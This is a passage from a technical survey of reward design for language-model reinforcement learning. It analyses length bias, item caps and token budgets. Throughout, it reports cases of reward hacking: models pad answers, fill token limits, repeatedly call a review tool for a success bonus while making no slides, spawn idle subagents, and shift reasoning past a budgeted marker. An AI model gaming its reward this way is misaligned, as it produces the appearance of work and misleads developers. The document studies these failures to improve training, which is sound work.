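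It is therefore more likely that training favors coverage and that length is a by-product. For the same prompt, answers that met more "contain something" criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting "avoid something" criteria was unrelated to length. These are only correlations. Training with a rebalanced rubric would test the explanation directly, but Mahmoud and colleagues leave that for future work.

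A better verifier reduced the growth. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak verifier and 2.8 times as long with the strong one, while science answers became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long. This may be because the strong verifier more often required a full statement where the weak one accepted a passing mention, and passing mentions are the easiest way to earn reward from extra length.

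### Paying for length directly

Developers sometimes deliberately add a length bonus because they want a model to explain its reasoning. Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025), in *Chart-RVR*, trained small models to answer questions about charts. The reward included one point for an output of 150 to 400 tokens, the same as for a correct answer.

Some outputs reached the required length by repeating newlines or the same step. This usually happened early in training and could cause a collapse from which the model never recovered. Sinha and colleagues say it often affected small models that did not reliably write out their reasoning first. Such a model can produce a newline much more easily than another valid step, and it receives the same bonus for either.

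A two-step length reward replaced the single threshold. An output of at least 100 tokens earns half a point, and one longer than 150 tokens earns the full point. An output with more than five newlines in a row gets no length reward.

The lower step makes the increase more gradual. Suppose a model usually writes about 90 tokens. With a single threshold at 150, its outputs almost never earn the bonus, so the first to earn it may be padded, and training would then reinforce the padding. Adding a step at 100 tokens means that an output with one more sentence of real reasoning can earn some bonus.

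The newline rule blocks only one kind of filler, so a model could still repeat a step or pad with other characters. Another part of the reward probably discourages this by comparing the reasoning with a reference solution. Sinha and colleagues don't report how often padding occurred before or after the change, so it's unclear how much each part of the fix contributed. The bonus stops growing at 150 tokens, which removes the incentive to pad further.

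### When longer answers are better

Length bias would not be a fault if longer answers were better. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for more detail. If long answers are better on average, a reward unrelated to length must score them too low.

This objection also applies to the finding by Singhal and colleagues that 98 percent of WebGPT's reward gain came from longer outputs. Suppose training teaches a model to add a useful example to each answer, and the starting model's longer answers already contained such examples. The reward within each length bucket would not change, so the method would attribute the whole gain to length. The 98 percent is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of the gain due to padding than as an estimate of that share.

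Comparing answers of similar length avoids part of the problem. For *ODIN*, eight college students rated answers from pairs of models that wrote about the same amount. They preferred the models trained with *ODIN* to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, and their preference grew as the answers got longer. A liking for long answers alone could not explain this result. The comparison shows which model uses a given length better, but not how long an answer should be.

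Stack provides more direct evidence. The model trained on balanced pairs wrote about 40 percent less than the one trained with standard PPO and still won more often, although any preference for long answers among the judges would have favored the standard PPO model. At least in that setting, much of the extra length was probably not useful.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that as training continued, answers made more factual claims, including more wrong ones. For a given prompt, answers that met more "contain something" criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20), but not a higher share of wrong claims. The added claims seem to have been about as reliable as the earlier ones, so readers got more correct information along with more errors.

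Whether that is an improvement depends on what the reader needs. The judges without a rubric thought it wasn't, but they were instructed to penalize padding and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. Judges with other instructions might have rated the long answers somewhat higher. The drop in relevance, from 5.91 to 4.82, is harder to explain as a preference for brevity, because it suggests that some of the added text was off topic.

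## What does a cap on the number of items prevent, and when does it fail?

When a reward grows with the number of items, the developer can limit that number. The four common ways to do this give the model different incentives. Suppose each item earns one point and the limit is $K = 5$. The table shows the reward for lists of different lengths.

| Rule | 3 items | 5 items | 8 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
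| No cap | 3 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| Hard stop: generation ends at 5 | 3 | 5 | impossible | impossible |
| Ceiling: later items earn nothing | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Overuse penalty: each later item loses 1 point, up to 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Target: 5 points × smaller count ÷ larger count | 3 | 5 | 3.1 | 1.25 |

A hard stop is the only rule the model can't break. But the reward still favors filling the list and packing more into each item. The model may also reach the limit before finishing the task, as the chemistry agent did.

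If the reward counts at most five items, a sixth neither raises nor lowers it. *GRAD* caps its reward for the number of examples in this way. The model can still keep writing, and it will if another part of the reward rises with length. A cap that counts only correct items can even lengthen the list, because a model that is right half the time needs about ten attempts to earn all five points.

An overuse penalty discourages the model from producing more than five items if the penalty is larger than the reward an extra item adds elsewhere. It doesn't discourage padding below the threshold.

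A target also penalises short lists. This is useful if the user wants five items, but a model with only two good ones can avoid the penalty by inventing three more.

### A target of ten reasoning blocks

A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills in many at once, rather than writing one token at a time. It usually works through the text in blocks of a fixed size, such as 32 tokens. Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *Break the Block*, observed that a fixed boundary can split a calculation. Their method, b1, trains the model to end each block itself by writing a marker, ideally at the end of a reasoning step.

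The reward has three equally weighted parts. One scores the task itself, mainly the answer. Another is the share of blocks in which the model is less uncertain about its tokens than it was in the block before. The last part counts blocks. For $n$ blocks and a target of $K$, it is

$$R_{\rm ind} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\log(n+1)}{\log(K+1)}\right)$$

Jiang and colleagues set $K$ to 10 in every experiment. Two blocks then score 0.46, five score 0.75, and ten or more score 1. An eleventh block does not lower the score, so $K$ is a ceiling in the formula, although they call it a target.

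If $K$ were 1,000, ten blocks would earn only 0.35 and a hundred would earn 0.67, so adding markers would keep raising the reward long after the model ran out of steps. The paper illustrates this with a short profit calculation. With a suitable target, the output has two blocks, each containing a whole step. With an extremely large target, markers surround individual numbers inside a step. With no control, a marker follows almost every word, and most of the words that made the calculation readable are gone.

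This is a single illustration, without marker counts or accuracy figures. The paper's sensitivity tests vary the weights of the reward's parts but keep the target at 10, so they can't show how large the target has to be before the model starts splitting steps, or whether a target of 5 would have worked better.

A target of 10 already gives the model some reason to split steps. The Countdown benchmark asks for sums such as 71 + 32 − 12 = 91, which takes two operations. Writing ten blocks instead of two would earn an extra 0.54, when a correct answer earns 1. Yet in a published solution to a different maths problem, the trained model wrote five blocks, one per step, earning only three quarters of the count reward. The uncertainty part of the reward may discourage splitting, since Jiang and colleagues found that cutting a calculation in half tends to make the model less certain, which would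 lower that part.

They also trained models without one part or the other. The table gives accuracy in percent, and every version includes the task reward.

| Version | Countdown | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size blocks | 39.45 | 34.20 |
| Count part only | 44.14 | 35.00 |
| Uncertainty part only | 55.86 | 36.60 |
| Both parts | 58.98 | 37.40 |

Most of the gain comes from the uncertainty part. In a further test, they replaced it with a reward based on the number of valid blocks, and the model did slightly worse than with fixed-size blocks on all four benchmarks. Each difference was fewer than ten questions, so this is weak evidence of harm, but it gives no sign that extra blocks help by themselves.

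### A penalty above a threshold

In *ATLAS*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images using five special tokens. Each token stands for a visual operation, such as drawing a line or marking a region. The model writes the token and continues reasoning as if it had performed the operation, though nothing is drawn.

The reward includes a bonus for using these tokens and a penalty for using too many. Each token above a threshold adds the same amount to the penalty, up to a maximum. The full system scored 51.3 percent on BLINK, a test of visual understanding. Without the overuse penalty, the score fell to 47.0 percent and the model wrote up to 18.7 special tokens per output. (This is presumably the highest of several averages, since a single output can't contain 18.7 tokens.) Removing the length penalty or the reward for correct formatting lowered the score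 less, to 49.2 and 50.0 percent respectively.

Guo and colleagues write that the model produced the extra tokens to accumulate the usage bonus, but the bonus as they describe it can't accumulate. The model gets it if the output contains at least one special token and the answer is correct, so a second special token doesn't increase the reward.

A model might still write several tokens to make sure it includes one. If the number per output followed a Poisson distribution, an average of 4.6 would put at least one token in 99 percent of outputs. The researchers' examples already average 4.8, so the bonus as described gives the model almost no reason to write more, and certainly no reason to average 18.7.

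The code may give the bonus for each token, contrary to the description. The overuse could also come from a change that Guo and colleagues made to GRPO. Ordinary GRPO spreads its update over the whole output, of which special tokens make up about 2 percent, so they added an extra update for those tokens alone. In a successful output, that update makes every special token more likely, including the ones that didn't help. The paper doesn't test either explanation, so the cause of the overuse remains unclear. The drop of 4.3 points is still decent evidence that the penalty was useful in this system, although there were no repeated runs.

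Limiting the total penalty could be a weakness if each token earns reward. Suppose tokens earn 0.02 each, and every token beyond the fifth loses 0.1, up to a total of 0.5. Five tokens then earn 0.10 and ten earn −0.30. The penalty reaches its maximum at ten tokens, so the reward rises with each further token, and above 30 tokens the model earns more than it did with five. A model that starts below five tokens is unlikely to learn to produce more than 30, because the reward is lower in between, but a model that starts far above five might never learn to produce fewer.

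Guo and colleagues don't give the threshold, so we can't tell whether the trained model writes as many special tokens as the penalty allows. It probably doesn't, since it averaged 0.81 per question on the jigsaw puzzles in BLINK.

### Thirty-five turns and no slides

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make slide presentations with 14 tools for searching the web, planning, and creating, editing and reviewing slides. The model had at most 35 turns, with one tool call per turn. The reward for a turn was the change in the quality of the slides, plus 0.01 if the call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. Finishing the presentation added another 0.1.

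The model completed 95.8 percent of its assignments after 200 training steps but none after 1,000. By then it called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. That tool always reports success, even when there are no slides, so the model collected a reward of 35 × 0.01 = 0.35. The decline had begun by step 300, when the model made two useful calls and then called the review tool on the remaining 33 turns.

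The turn limit kept the number of wasted calls to 35. A limit of 70 would have allowed twice as many, for a reward of 0.70. A lower limit would have saved money but still would not have produced any slides.

The 0.01 bonus is the most obvious cause, but it can't be the full explanation. The model from step 200 reached an average quality of 0.724 in about 22 turns. Under the same rules, that would earn a total reward of roughly 1.0, almost three times what the reviewing model received.

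The training updates used a different reward, which punished failure much more heavily. A failed call scored −1, and output that the software couldn't read as a call scored −2. Late in training the best scores were 0.000, which Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam trace to review calls, which earned no reward but never failed.

They also compared only two rollouts at a time, so only the order of the two scores matters, not the gap between them. A call to create a slide scores higher than a review if it succeeds and lower if it fails. Training should therefore favour reviewing as long as more than half of the calls to create slides fail. The scores are consistent with this. The average between steps 150 and 199 was −0.655, which would mean that about two thirds of calls failed if each failure lost 1 point and successes scored close to zero.

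If this account is right, a cap on the bonus would not have prevented the collapse. Even if only the first two reviews could earn it, a third would still score 0, which is better than risking −1 on a slide.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame the bonus, the small groups and the absence of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They propose either penalizing the use of tools that only report information or lowering the reward each time the model uses one. They also propose making the reward for the finished presentation outweigh the rest. They haven't tested any of these remedies.

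### At least three lines of reasoning

A reward for quantity doesn't always lead to padding. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, a language model wrote 50 candidate rewards for training a small model on school maths problems. The most successful one gives 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, 2 for two lines and 1 for one, and subtracts a point if the reasoning section is missing or empty. It doesn't depend on the answer, but the researchers always combined it with rewards that do. Accuracy was 64.9 percent with the line reward and 43.8 percent without it.

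The researchers considered this reward easy to hack, so they checked the outputs for padding. The trained model wrote 6.13 lines on average. Correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.47 against 5.51), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63 percent against 51). They concluded that the model was not simply adding empty lines.

The code skips blank lines, so the model had no reason to add them. But the code counts repeated lines, although the paper describes it as counting only distinct ones, so writing the same sentence three times would earn full marks.

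This reward was probably safe because its ceiling was low. About nine in ten outputs had three lines or more. When every rollout in a group reaches three lines, the line reward has no effect on the advantages, and the reward for correct answers determines which rollouts the update reinforces.

The audit gives no line count for a model trained without this reward, so it can't show whether six lines is more than the model would have written anyway. Comparing right answers with wrong ones also misses any padding that occurs in both. And if the model had learned to spread one calculation over two lines, the share of lines with arithmetic could stay high. The researchers say they have ruled out only the most obvious hack. Training lasted 500 steps. The slide agent went from its best checkpoint to a collapsed one in 100 steps, so a single healthy checkpoint is limited evidence about what longer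 training would do.

### Paying for subagents

Some systems let a model split a task among subagents, which are additional model runs that can work in parallel. A model trained only on final results may never split tasks, so developers have a reason to reward the splitting itself.

According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot AI did so when it trained Kimi K2.5. The reward was

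$$r = r_{\rm perf} + \lambda_1 r_{\rm parallel} + \lambda_2 r_{\rm finish}$$

where $r_{\rm perf}$ scores the result, $r_{\rm parallel}$ rewards running subagents in parallel, and $r_{\rm finish}$ is a further term tied to finishing. With only a simple bonus for parallel work, a model can start subagents that do nothing useful, which the survey calls pseudo-parallelism. The survey credits the finishing term with limiting this.

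Moonshot also reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training, so the bonus encourages the model to try subagents early on, but by the end the reward depends only on the result. This removes the incentive to start idle subagents without a cap on their number. However, a model that has already learned to start them may keep doing so, because the remaining reward is the same with or without them if they don't change the result.

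*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) uses no bonus. It trains a team of research agents on final results and records the total work and the time saved only as measurements, so nothing in the reward discourages waste either.

The number of subagents a model runs is a poor measure of what developers want from them. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested how well existing models direct teams of subagents. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. A cap on subagents would limit spending but wouldn't make the model divide the work sensibly.

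### Choosing the number

Suppose three kinds of question are equally common and call for 2, 5 and 12 items, and the model always lists as many items as the cap allows. The table shows the total errors for one question of each kind.

| Cap | Surplus items | Missing items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 12 | 17 | 0 |

If a missing item is as bad as a surplus one, the best cap is 5, with ten errors. If a missing item is three times as bad, the best cap is 12. In general, let $W$ be the number of items a question calls for, and suppose a missing item is $m$ times as bad as a surplus one. Raising the cap from $K$ to $K+1$ recovers a missing item when $W > K$ and adds a surplus one otherwise, so it is worthwhile as long as

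$$P(W \le K) < \frac{m}{1+m}$$

The cap should be the median of $W$ when $m = 1$, and high enough for about three quarters of questions when $m = 3$. Even the best cap leaves ten errors when $m = 1$, because no single number suits both questions that call for 2 items and questions that call for 12.

A cap is easier to set when the model rarely reaches it. If the rest of the reward already discourages producing too many items, as F1 does, the cap is needed only for rare failures and can be set high.

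Papers that use a cap tend not to compare it with alternatives. Jiang and colleagues use 10 blocks for Sudoku, Countdown and two sets of maths problems, although they introduced b1 because different tasks need blocks of different sizes. Dividing 256 tokens into 10 blocks gives each block about 26 tokens, whatever the problem.

The right cap also depends on the model. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that on randomly chosen programming tasks, subagents multiplied the cost several times for a small gain. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 percent of the hidden tests alone and 77 percent with subagents. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88 percent alone, and subagents added only 2 points. A cap chosen for the older model would therefore let the newer one use many expensive subagents it hardly needs. The same can happen within a single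 training run, because the policy improves after the developer chooses the cap.

Setting a separate cap for each prompt avoids the loss caused by using one cap for all of them. The assignments for the slide agent asked for between 6 and 10 slides, and part of its reward rose with the number of slides only up to the number requested. The model from step 200 made 7.0 slides on average, close to the 7.3 of the three strongest models in the comparison. But this works only because the person asking for a presentation can say how long it should be, while someone asking for the bugs in a program usually doesn't know how many there are.

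## What does a length budget prevent, and when does it fail?

A length budget limits tokens instead of items, so the developer doesn't have to define an item or guess how many a question needs. Developers use budgets mostly on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because a single output can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

### Why reasoning gets longer when only the answer counts

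Training for reasoning usually rewards only the final answer, with 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Outputs still tend to get longer during training.

One cause is that longer reasoning often works. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, found that accuracy on maths problems rose roughly with the logarithm of output length, so each doubling of length added a similar number of points. But Zhu and Li (2025), in their survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, conclude that extremely long reasoning doesn't consistently improve results and that the best length depends on the task.

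Another cause lies in the training algorithm. The basic version of GRPO averages the loss over each rollout's tokens before it averages over rollouts:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{i,t}$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $\ell_{i,t}$ is the contribution of one token, which scales with the rollout's advantage. Each token in a 2,000-token rollout therefore counts a tenth as much as a token in a 200-token rollout.

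Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this division weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. Suppose two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1, are identical up to token 199, then one stops at token 200 and the other continues to token 2,000. The update lowers the probability of stopping with a weight of 1/200 and the probability of continuing with a weight of only 1/2,000, so the model becomes more likely to continue. If both answers were right, the same division would make it more likely to stop. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that outputs therefore get longer when the model is usually wrong and shorter when it is usually right.

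Liu and colleagues corrected this by dividing by a constant instead of the rollout's length. They also stopped dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition maths with both versions. Under ordinary GRPO, the outputs kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers on the test questions much shorter. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. All five open-source PPO programs they checked had the same problem of dividing by the length of the output.

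Other papers disagree about how much this matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a related training method led to longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones, as the explanation predicts. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes the effect as minor in GRPO, where right and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that limits updates for whole outputs instead of single tokens. The correction doesn't seem to make models more accurate. *VL Norm* (2025) reported an average score of 0.680 with GRPO's averaging and 0.662 with Dr. GRPO's, across number puzzles and maths for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

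A length budget can remove a check that would have caught an error as easily as it removes repetition. Correcting the loss does not remove useful reasoning, so it is sensible to do that before setting a budget.

### Cutting outputs off

The simplest budget is a hard cut-off, which stops generation after a fixed number of tokens. On a maths problem, an output cut off before its final answer counts as wrong. Training therefore strongly favours outputs that finish in time, but a sound solution that needed another hundred tokens scores no better than a wrong one. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, treats these penalties as noise in the reward.

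The ByteDance researchers first tried overlong filtering, which leaves outputs that hit the limit out of the update. Filtering raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, from 30 to 36 percent. They later added a penalty that grows as an output approaches the limit:

$$R_{\rm length} = \begin{cases} 0 & T \le L_{\max}-L_{\rm cache} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\rm cache})-T}{L_{\rm cache}} & L_{\max}-L_{\rm cache} < T \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & T > L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

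With a limit $L_{\max}$ of 20,480 tokens and a penalty zone $L_{\rm cache}$ of 4,096, the penalty begins after 16,384 tokens. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A right answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the zone, loses half a point to the penalty and scores 0.5. A right answer that finishes just before the limit scores about 0, but a short wrong answer scores −1, so the penalty creates no incentive to give up early.

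Adding this penalty raised accuracy from 38 to 41 percent. Replacing GRPO's averaging with an average over all the tokens in the group raised accuracy by another percentage point and made length grow more steadily. The researchers introduced their changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

The penalty has no effect below 16,384 tokens. A model that pads a 5,000-token solution to 15,000 tokens loses nothing.

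*VL Norm* tested both devices with a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and neither helped. Filtering led to the longest outputs, probably because it removed the penalty for running over the limit. The gradual penalty led to the shortest outputs, which limited the model's exploration and accuracy. These results don't contradict those in *DAPO*, since they cover only one task and one small model and the length limits differed, but they suggest that a penalty suited to one task may be too strict for another. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) makes the penalty easier to adjust by giving it a variable slope and a floor, so that a very long correct answer keeps some of its reward.

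### Putting the target in the prompt

*L1* gives each training prompt its own length target instead of using one fixed limit for every question. It draws the target at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens and adds an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to the prompt. The model learns to adjust its length to the instruction, so a user can choose the length after training.

If $q$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $N$ is the target, the reward for the version called L1-Exact is

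$$r = q-\alpha\,|N-T|$$

Aggarwal and Welleck set $\alpha$ to 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3. If the target is 3,600 tokens and the model solves the problem in 600, it loses 0.9 of its 1 point. The L1-Exact reward therefore encourages filler on easy questions, just as a target for the number of items encourages invented items.

A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum:

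$$r = q\times\mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha(N-T)+0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

The clip function keeps the multiplier between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the target length earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and a longer one earns less.

L1-Exact was about 1 percentage point less accurate than the same 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without length targets, while L1-Max matched that model. L1-Max often used as few as half the tokens L1-Exact did. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions scored 20 to 25 points higher than S1, which controls length only when the model is in use, by cutting the reasoning off or inserting the word "Wait" to prolong it. Training with a target therefore taught the model to reason within the space available. The model did less checking in short outputs, where words associated with verification and self-correction were about half as frequent at 512 tokens as at 4,096.

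On maths, the average length was within about 3 percent of the target, but outputs that were too long and too short cancelled out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which counts misses in both directions, was 18 percent, and longer training reduced it to 10 percent. On other subjects, the average missed the target by 20 to 40 percent, mostly when the prompt asked for long reasoning on general-knowledge questions that didn't need it.

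Later work has mostly replaced arbitrary targets with a few fixed ones. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with five budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, using the L1-Exact reward for about 300 steps and then L1-Max for about 100. Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, trained a model for mobile phones with budgets of 1,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. A correct answer keeps its full reward up to $(1-m)B$ tokens, where $B$ is the budget. The reward then falls linearly to zero at $(1+m)B$, where $m$ sets the width of the slope.

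The table compares these rules for a correct answer with a budget of 3,000 tokens. The *DAPO* penalty starts at 2,400 tokens, $\alpha$ is 0.0003 and $m$ is 0.2. The two rules that stop generation at 3,000 tokens cut off the longest answer before its conclusion.

| Rule | 1,000 tokens | 2,700 tokens | 3,300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *DAPO* penalty | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| L1-Exact | 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
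| L1-Max | 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Bondarenko and colleagues | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

L1-Exact is the only rule that gives the shortest answer less reward than longer ones. L1-Max and Bondarenko and colleagues' rule multiply the correctness score by a length term, so a wrong answer gets zero at any length. Neither rule rewards a model for short wrong answers, but neither directly trains it to shorten its wrong answers.

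### A query rewriter that filled its limit

*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model exploited a hard limit of 30 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained to rewrite search queries more clearly on a large short-video platform. Its input is the query and the last video the user watched.

Nobody can say what the correct rewrite is, so the reward uses the relevance model that already ranks videos for the search engine. That model scores how well a rewrite matches videos that users clicked ($S_{\rm pos}$), videos that users saw and ignored ($S_{\rm neg}$), and random videos ($S_{\rm rand}$). The reward is

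$$r_{\rm base} = \frac{S_{\rm pos}^{1.1}}{S_{\rm neg}}\left(\frac{S_{\rm pos}}{S_{\rm rand}}\right)^{0.05}$$

kept between 0.05 and 20. For each query, the model writes 30 candidate rewrites, and training teaches it to prefer the two with the highest rewards to the two with the lowest. This isn't GRPO, but it also compares outputs written for the same prompt.

During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer each week. Wen and colleagues found two reasons.

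The model had learned to hedge within the limit by adding phrases for several things the user might want. Suppose someone watches a video about a sports car and then searches for "jaguar". The rewrite "jaguar sports car" would be enough, but the model might add the price, the interior and the top speed. The relevance model slightly favours rewrites that share more words with a video. The videos users clicked also tended to cover more interests than those they ignored, so the extra words raised $S_{\rm pos}$ and left $S_{\rm neg}$ almost unchanged.

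A cut-off discourages long outputs only when the end of the output affects the score. It usually removes the answer from a maths solution, but the first 30 tokens of a list of search terms still work as a query. The relevance model received only those 30 tokens, because the search engine would use only those. A query rewrite that would have continued to 60 tokens therefore scored the same as one that had the same first 30 tokens and ended there.

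The researchers multiplied the reward by two small penalties:

$$r = r_{\rm base}\times\min\left(\frac{25}{T},\,1\right)^{0.05}\times 0.98^{\,c}$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the limit cut the rewrite off and 0 otherwise. The first factor penalizes rewrites longer than 25 tokens, which addresses the hedging. The factor of 0.98 penalizes rewrites that don't end on their own.

A rewrite that hits the limit keeps 99.1 percent of its reward after the first penalty and 97.1 percent after both. Training depends on which of the 30 rewrites rank highest, so when many have similar rewards, a 3 percent difference can decide which ones the model learns to prefer.

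Wen and colleagues trained two models on the same week of data, one with the penalties and one without, and tested both on the following week:

| | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites cut off | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Overall reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| $S_{\rm pos}$ | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| $S_{\rm pos}/S_{\rm rand}$ | 11.38 | 11.83 |

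The small rise in the overall reward is weak evidence that the rewrites improved, because Wen and colleagues define this reward as including the penalties. If they scored both models that way, the difference in cut-off rates alone would put the second model's average about 1.3 percent above the first's, nearly the whole gain. The other two scores contain no length penalty and rose by 5 and 4 percent, so they are better evidence that the shorter rewrites were no worse.

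The rise in $S_{\rm pos}$ is a little puzzling, since hedging was supposed to have inflated it. Perhaps the extra phrases helped only some queries and hurt others. Wen and colleagues didn't test the two penalties separately, even in their experiments on real users. The problem became smaller, but the limit still cut off 38 percent of rewrites.

### The monitoring rule that caught it

All three reward measures were still improving while the average length rose slowly and the cut-off rate rose sharply. The researchers noticed the problem because they also tracked four measures of stability: average length, the cut-off rate, how widely the model spread its probability over the ten most likely next tokens, and how low a probability it assigned to its own output.

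Each week, a newly trained model replaces the current one only if all three reward measures improve and all four stability measures stay within set ranges. Fixed ranges help catch slow drift, which can look harmless when each model is compared only with the one before it. Over the following five months, the rule accepted 16 of 20 new models. It rejected three because a stability measure was out of range and one because its overall reward fell. Wen and colleagues report that a rule based on reward alone would have accepted the three unstable models.

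Any developer who uses a hard limit can easily count the outputs that reach it. More than four in five rewrites reached the 30-token limit, which a reader could miss by looking only at their average length of 27.56 tokens.

### A budget on only part of the output

Reasoning models usually separate their reasoning from the final response with special tokens. Since the reasoning is the longest part, a developer might apply the budget only to it. Bondarenko and colleagues tried this early in their work on mobile phones. The model quickly learned to close the reasoning block early and continue reasoning in the final response, where the budget didn't apply.

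When the policy moves text across the marker, it keeps the content and changes only how the reward counts it, just as it does when it packs several facts into one numbered item. Moving the text is also worse for the user, who has to read the reasoning before finding the answer.

Counting every token in the output removed the advantage of closing the block early. Bondarenko and colleagues report that this fixed the problem, and that the model kept the expected format even without a separate reward for it. They don't say how often the model had closed the block early or how much reasoning it had moved out of it.

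They tested the final models on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. At the four smaller limits, the software stopped the reasoning and prompted the model to answer immediately. The two trained models differ in how strongly training penalised them for moving away from the starting model.

| Limit in tokens | Before training | Stronger penalty | Weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34% | 62% | 72% |
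| 2,000 | 57% | 78% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 73% | 85% | 84% |
| 6,000 | 83% | 90% | 85% |
| 32,000 | 95% | 92% | 90% |

Training helped most under tight limits, where the original model often ran out of space before it finished. With ample space, the original model was still the most accurate, by 3 to 5 points. The budget shortened outputs by a factor of about 2.4 on average. These results suggest that most of the cut text was unnecessary but some was useful.

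The published examples fit this reading. When asked for the value of $(26^2-24^2-10)^2-10^2$, the original model soon found the right answer, 8000, and then checked it by several other methods, using 3,118 tokens. The trained model worked through the calculation once, using 810 tokens. The extra checks were wasted on this easy problem, but similar checks may have caught mistakes on harder ones. Bondarenko and colleagues chose these examples to show the savings, so we can't tell from them which problems the shorter reasoning got wrong.

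### When every output reaches the limit

A limit can also stop the model from learning at all, if it makes every rollout in a group score the same.

The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a small public demonstration. The author trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters. For a summary of $C$ characters, the reward was

$$r = -|20-C|$$

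The training software stopped each output after 256 tokens and compared eight outputs per post. Before training had covered 1 percent of the data, the model was filling all 256 tokens with random numbers. Every output then had the same length and therefore the same reward, and the model stopped improving. From then on, only the penalty for moving away from the starting model affected the updates.

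The reward for short outputs probably led to outputs of maximum length because the reward counted characters while the limit counted tokens. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so 256 tokens of English would contain about 1,000 characters and score around −980. This model's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, so 256 digits contain only 256 characters and score −236. If most early outputs ran to the limit anyway, the model could easily raise its reward by switching to digits. Ending the output after a few words would have raised the reward much further, but once the model almost never did so, no group contained a short output to learn from.

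Larger training runs can also lose some of their signal this way. Suppose every output that hits the limit scores zero, and each group has eight independent rollouts. A group then gives no signal if all eight hit the limit. This happens in only 0.4 percent of groups when half of all outputs hit the limit, but in 20 percent when 82 percent do, as in the query rewriter without penalties, and in 66 percent when 95 percent do. A developer who sets a 2,000-token limit for a model that usually writes 6,000 may start with hardly any usable groups.

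*DAPO* discards uninformative groups and samples more prompts until every group in the batch has both right and wrong answers. This raised accuracy from 42 to 50 percent, the largest gain from any single change in the paper. The method works only while some groups still contain answers with different rewards, and in the Reddit experiment none did.

Gradual penalties help because they give outputs of different lengths different rewards, which is why Aggarwal and Welleck chose one for L1-Max. But these penalties also level off eventually. With $\alpha$ at 0.0003, L1-Max gives zero reward to every answer more than about 1,700 tokens over its target. It is therefore safer to start with a budget that many of the model's outputs already meet and tighten it as they get shorter.

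The blog post's other suggested remedies include a larger model, a better prompt, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model and a lower token limit. A lower limit would bring the outputs closer to 20 characters, but it wouldn't make them summaries. With a limit of 20 tokens, 20 random digits would earn the highest possible reward, because the original reward didn't depend on what the summary contained. Another suggestion, using a language model to penalize incoherent text, addresses this directly.

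## What happens when each token or item carries a cost?

A length budget has no effect until an output approaches the limit. A per-token or per-item cost applies from the start, so in principle the model stops when another token or item would add less reward than its cost takes away. The developer has to decide whether to subtract the cost from the reward or multiply the reward by a discount, whether to apply the cost to every output or only to correct ones, and whether to fix its size or vary it with the question.

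### A short wrong answer and a long right one

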